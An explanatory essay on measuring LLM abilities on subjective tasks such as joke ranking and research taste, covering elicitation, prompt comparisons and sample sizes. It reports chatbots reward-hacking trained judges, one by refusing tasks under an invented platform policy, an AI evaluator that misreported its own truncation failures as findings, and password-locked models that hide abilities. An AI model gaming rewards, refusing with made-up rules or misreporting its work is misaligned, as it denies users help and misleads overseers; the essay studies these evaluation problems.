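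The amount of training needed gives some indication of whether the model learned a crowd's sense of humour from the training or already had it. A few dozen pairs could hardly teach it, so if they produced most of the gain, the ability was probably there already, whereas thousands of pairs could teach a good deal. The caption researchers report results for only one amount, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

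Training on the same 6,000 outcomes raised GPT-4.1's score by about 25 points but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues describe their training as eliciting a capability because GPT-4.1 must have brought something to it that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked, perhaps more recent knowledge of AI research. But a stronger model may also learn new things faster, which would produce the same difference.

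The results on Reddit stories suggest the opposite. When Fein and colleagues trained models to give only a verdict, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Such small models are unlikely to have already had a hidden ability to tell which stories people enjoy, so they probably learned most of it from the training pairs.

Sometimes training fixes a simpler problem, which is that the model's choice depends on the order of the options. On Mule and colleagues' pairs from other fields, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 3.6%, far below what guessing would score, because it nearly always changed its choice when the order changed. On their main test, a model that guessed but stuck to its guess would have scored about 50%, so more than half of the rise from 20.1% to 77.1% could come from consistency alone. Becoming consistent is different from gaining a new taste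 or revealing a hidden one, so researchers should measure consistency separately before drawing conclusions about either.

A model can sometimes gain an ability without a long list of labelled pairs. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models rank proposed changes to AI systems by how well they would work. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised Spearman's rho by 0.27, and it could improve the ranking more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. The models had lacked information about that setting, and a model that has never seen how a crowd votes may be in the same position.

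### Trained judges as a source of rewards

Developers often want a trained judge to train other models, and a judge that agrees closely with people on a fixed test may still be unsafe for this purpose. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of human raters. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used the smaller judges' scores as rewards to train chatbots. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the chatbots' answers.

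On the fixed test, the small judges agreed well with gpt-oss-120b, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for the largest judge that did not reason and 0.89 for the best one that did. But the two kinds of judge had very different effects when used as rewards. Chatbots trained with the judges that did not reason got almost perfect scores from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then collapsed. The chatbots had learned to exploit flaws in the judges, which is called reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge detailed written criteria raised its alpha from 0.88 to 0.90 but didn't prevent reward hacking.

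Chatbots trained with reasoning judges also kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's scores, but the best-scoring one, based on Llama 3.1 8B, got its scores with a trick. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used the same approach. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public creative-writing test, where the chatbot scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

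Agreement on the fixed test did not predict these results. Two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had alphas of 0.86 and 0.85. The first had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and it produced chatbots that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The second had learned from the scores alone, and its chatbots collapsed in the same way as those trained without reasoning. The fixed test contains ordinary answers, but training pushes a chatbot toward whatever the judge overrates. People would probably have rejected the fake policies at once, but none took part in the scoring.

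## What a failed prompt shows in a capability evaluation

A magazine that wants help sorting caption entries only needs to know how well a model does with the prompt the magazine will use. An evaluator who wants to know what the model is capable of must also consider that a better prompt might have raised the score. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability. If a model ranks jokes badly, it may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Evaluators try to raise the score, which is called elicitation, before they conclude that an ability is absent.

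Elicitation can fail for mundane reasons. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. Astra limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A score can also overstate ability, for example if the model saw the answers in training or the evaluator tried many prompts and reported only the one that happened to score highest. The score is a lower bound on ability only if the evaluator has ruled out such problems.

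### Where judgment enters capability tests

Epoch AI, the research group that gave Astra this task, tests models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it sets for employees. In October 2026, the two best models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended tasks that involve judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even with many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from.

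*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results show whether Epoch can delegate a task to the models, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack judgment. One cluttered chart can't show whether Fable 5.1 has no sense of design or the examples failed to convey what Epoch wanted.

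Other capability tests also involve opinions. Persuasion tests depend on how readers react to a text, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that safety testers who probe a model for weaknesses often rate its risk subjectively. Many tests also use LLM judges to grade open-ended work, and a badly prompted judge can understate the ability of every model it grades.

*TastyBench* (2025) concluded that models do not have superhuman research taste, which includes the ability to choose good projects, because models near the frontier did badly on its test. The test measured taste by how well models could predict, from summaries of papers, how quickly those papers gained citations. But the researchers also suspected that citations are a flawed measure of taste. If they are right, a model with excellent taste could also have done badly.

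### Research taste under different prompts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing them with a partner. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

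The researchers ran the models at their highest reasoning setting and presented each pair in both orders. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, narrowly better than guessing, and no other model was distinguishable from guessing. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included the rubric the human raters used and examples of the raters' preferences.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
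|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric raised all five scores, by an average of 7 points. Adding examples to the rubric helped two models and hurt three, and the average change was zero. Similarly, in the Persian study by Modarres and colleagues, adding examples to written definitions made no measurable difference. With examples in the prompt, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

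Reasoning effort mattered for Fable 5, which scored 48% at the lowest setting. An evaluator who tested it only at that setting would have found no sign of research taste. No other model improved with more reasoning on both tasks, comparing pairs of proposals and scoring them one at a time.

The clearest elicitation failure came from including the question each proposal answered in the prompt as context. One such question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Under the rubric, raters were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. On pairs written for the same question, 42% of their predictions seemed to rest on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% on other pairs. When the researchers deleted the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points, or about three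 pairs.

According to the post announcing *TASTE*, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it scored only about 23% on the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would rarely score that low, so Fable 5 could apparently tell those proposals apart but preferred the ones the researchers liked less.

Readers of the post objected that the comparison with people was unfair because the researchers could discuss their scores and the models could not. One reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web, so the test had understated what both could do. One of the researchers replied that a good reasoning model should use its thinking time better than a simulated discussion would, but expected that some scaffold (software that organises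 a model's work into steps) would raise the scores. Fable 5's 60% and the human 77% are therefore best read as lower bounds.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

When a model fails a test, evaluators usually don't know whether it has the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) addresses this problem by training models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers knew what a locked model could do, so they could check whether an elicitation method recovered the ability without the password.

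Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, often recovered the whole ability from a few high-quality demonstrations. Training on one locked capability could also unlock others, even ones with a different password. A locked model therefore still has the ability when it fails with ordinary prompts, and a small amount of training can reveal it.

The comparison with joke ranking is loose, because the researchers built a switch into their models, while a model that ranks jokes badly has probably just never learned what readers find funny. Roger also warns that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. For subjective tasks, the demonstrations are human ratings. One reader's vote is a poor demonstration when readers disagree about the joke, so fine-tuning on such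 votes could fail even if the model had the ability.

### Better reasoning without better results

A prompt can make a model's reasoning look better without improving its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested this on a chemistry task with right answers. A model had to identify which of 20 mechanisms was driving a simulated reaction. It could choose up to five experiments, and after each one it was told how well every mechanism fitted the data so far.

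The standard prompt gave only general goals. The four-step prompt told the model to state which mechanisms were still plausible, identify how they differed, design an experiment to test that difference, and predict what each mechanism would produce. Two LLM judges scored each step of the written reasoning from 0 to 2. The table shows how often each prompt led to the right mechanism, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in percentage points.

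| Model | Standard | Four-step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 57.0% | −4.0 (−12.0 to 3.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 54.5% | −3.0 (−11.5 to 5.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% | 46.5% | −5.5 (−13.5 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 46.5% | −0.5 (−9.5 to 8.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% | 51.3% | +4.5 (−4.0 to 13.6) |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.0% | −4.0 (−11.5 to 3.5) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% | 39.5% | −4.0 (−12.0 to 4.0) |
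| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% | 37.6% | −4.1 (−13.2 to 4.6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 41.0% | +1.5 (−6.5 to 9.5) |

The judges gave all nine models higher scores for prediction. The prompt had asked for explicit predictions, and the judges gave points for them, so the rise mainly shows that the models followed instructions. With the standard prompt, models that predicted better also tended to find the right mechanism more often (rho = 0.74). But raising the prediction scores through the prompt did not detectably improve accuracy, so good predictions may be a sign of a strong model more than a cause of its success.

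Every interval for the change in accuracy includes zero. Kuroki and colleagues correctly say that this shows neither that accuracy improved nor that the prompts are equivalent. For Claude Opus 4.7, the interval runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 3. The width of the intervals implies that the two prompts led to different outcomes on roughly 30% to 40% of the reactions. At that rate, a test with 200 reactions can reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more.

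The nine results are more informative together. The average change is −2.1 points, with an interval from about −4.9 to 0.6 if the models' results are independent. The true interval is probably wider, because every model was tested on the same reactions and the results aren't fully independent. Even so, a general gain of several points looks unlikely.

The test could detect a large effect. Removing the mechanism definitions from the prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 57.5% to 44.0%, a drop of about three times the likely standard error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy barely changed (61.0% to 60.5%), perhaps because it had another way to choose experiments. At least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, information about the task affected accuracy more than instructions on how to think did.

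### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher tries a plain prompt and a CoT prompt on the same pairs of jokes. Pairs that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. Let *q* be the share of pairs on which only one prompt is right, and *d* the gain from the CoT prompt. To detect the gain 80% of the time with the usual 5% significance test, the researcher needs about

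n = (1.96 + 0.84)² q / d²

pairs. If *q* is 20% and *d* is 3 points, the CoT prompt is right on 11.5% of pairs that the plain prompt gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 8.5%. The researcher then needs about 1,740 pairs. The table gives approximate numbers for other gains.

| Gain | Prompts differ on 20% of items | Prompts differ on 35% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 270 |
| 5 points | 630 | 1,100 |
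| 3 points | 1,740 | 3,050 |
| 1 point | 15,700 | 27,500 |

A standard equivalence test takes about 1,900 pairs to show that two equally good prompts differ by less than 3 points. Many of the experiments on subjective tasks were far smaller, so their null results don't rule out gains that would matter in practice.

With 92 pairs and 20% disagreement, *TASTE* can reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more. Its effective size is smaller than 92 because the pairs share 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that its size limits what anyone can learn from varying the prompt. Expanding it would take a lot of expert time. Four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group of five questions, or 90 hours in total for all 45 questions. At that rate, 1,740 pairs would take about 1,700 hours.

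Evaluators can reduce this cost by reusing judgments people have already made. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 1,099 machine-learning proposals taken from papers submitted to a conference, and it uses the reviewers' soundness scores. If one prompt was right and the other wrong on 20% of these proposals, the test could reliably detect an accuracy gain of about 4 percentage points. But soundness is only part of what makes an idea worth pursuing, and reviewers' scores are noisy.

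### Trying many prompts

An evaluator who wants the highest score will try many prompts, and part of the best prompt's lead will be luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 60% and any two differ in correctness on 20% of items. On a test of 100 items, the prompts' scores will vary by chance around their average with a standard deviation of √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 65% on the test, but its expected score on new items is still 60%.

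This inflation of 5 points is larger than many of the gains researchers have reported from better prompts. With 1,000 items, it shrinks to 1.5 points. It also means that the best score on the test items is no longer a lower bound on ability. In the *TASTE* results, the highest of the 20 scores is Kimi K3's 66%, well above Fable 5's 60%, but some of that lead could come from picking the highest score. Baig and colleagues used the rubric-only prompt for their main results.

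Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with difficulty measured from students' actual performance. They tried eight types of prompt and reported the best one for each model, which they picked using the full test set. On a test of this size, picking the best of eight by luck would raise rho by at most about 0.04. That is too little to explain the largest improvements, since prompts with reasoning or an expert role raised the rho of some open-weight models by up to 0.19. For their main comparison, they avoided any gain from lucky selection by choosing one prompt in advance.

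They also ran two automated searches with Google's Gemini Flash, in which a program repeatedly altered prompts and kept the better ones. One search began with a prompt that contained two examples and told the model to act as an education specialist. The prompt's structure and its typical error of 1.81 points stayed the same for 30 generations. The other search began without a prompt, reached a similar format by the third generation and then stopped improving.

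The researchers infer that the model had already learned in training what such prompts are meant to elicit, so searching further for a better prompt brings little improvement. But a search can stop finding better prompts long before a model reaches its limit. Rating every question as average in difficulty would have given an error of only 1.19. All ten models underrated the questions' difficulty, and adding a constant to each model's ratings reduced its error by 0.15 to 1.73 points. For these searches, the researchers report only the error, which indicates little about how well the model ranked the questions.

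Where a prompt search stops also depends on the agent running it. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) had agents look for prompts or scaffolds whose outputs would score well with a judge model that used a hidden rubric. Each score from the judge used up part of a fixed budget, and the researchers tested the final choice on new items. Agents did better with more access to the judge, but by default they did not use their full budget. Fable 5 beat all the other agents on small budgets, yet it gained nothing from the largest budget and ended near the level of Opus 4.6. An evaluator who relied on one agent and one budget might mistake a plateau in the search for the limit of what prompts can achieve.

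An evaluation that varies only the wording of one prompt can also miss improvements from a scaffold. In *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (Deng, 2026), research agents wrote a rubric for each task before starting, then checked and revised their work against it. This raised scores by an average of 2.1 points across three models on one benchmark, and by an average of 16.8 points across three agent systems on 20 tasks from another. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but the second gain is larger than most of the gains from rewording a prompt.

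### What a null result supports

After a failed prompt, a researcher can make several claims, and the stronger ones need more evidence.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This prompt improves this model's score by less than 3 points. | Enough items to put the upper end of the interval below 3 |
| Prompts of this kind don't help. | Several versions, tested on new items and other models |
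| No prompt would help. | No search can prove this, but a broad one that fails makes it more likely |
| The model lacks the ability. | Training on good ratings also fails, although another model or person can predict the same ratings |

An evaluator who wants to make the last claim could run four checks, starting with the one that can make the others unnecessary.

1. **Rater reliability.** A second group of people rates about 100 of the items. Before discussion, the *TASTE* researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, and even a perfect predictor could then have matched one researcher's choices at most about 62% of the time. A model's failure on such labels would have been almost uninformative. If an LLM judge does the grading, it needs the same check. In the chemistry study, the judges' average scores for each model's predictions correlated at 0.86 and 0.92 with those of two experts. For experiment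 design, one of the correlations was only 0.58, with an interval that included zero.
2. **Native reasoning on and off.** The evaluator runs the same prompt without reasoning and at the highest setting, and shows pairs in both orders. Fable 5's results on research proposals show why a single setting isn't enough.
3. **Prompt selection on separate items.** The evaluator tries rubrics, examples, joint comparison and different kinds of reasoning on one set of items, picks a prompt, and tests it once on another set. No item, or near-copy of one, should appear in both. For proposals or cartoons, this means splitting by question or by cartoon, because pairs that share one aren't independent.
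4. **A small fine-tune.** The evaluator trains the model on a few dozen reliable ratings, then on a few hundred, and tests each version on new items. The fewer ratings it takes to raise the score sharply, the more likely it is that the ability was already there. If nothing improves, although the ratings are reliable, the case that the model lacks the ability is much stronger.

The fourth check isn't always possible, because outside evaluators can't fine-tune every commercial model. When they can't, they can only say that the prompts they tried did not bring out the ability. Even a failed fine-tune doesn't prove the model lacks the ability, since other training data or a different training method might have worked.

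For most everyday uses, these checks are excessive. The magazine can compare two prompts on 100 caption pairs and keep the one with the higher score. If one prompt is really 3 points better and the two differ on 20% of pairs, the magazine will choose correctly about 75% of the time. A wrong choice lowers accuracy by 3 points, and editors still read the shortlist. Collecting 1,740 rated pairs to avoid that loss would probably cost more than the extra accuracy is worth.

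The case for checking is stronger when a developer plans to release a model because a test found no dangerous ability. Missing such an ability could cause irreversible harm, and 1,700 hours of expert time is a modest expense for a large company. For cases between these extremes, the second and third checks add little work because they need more runs of the model but few new human ratings.
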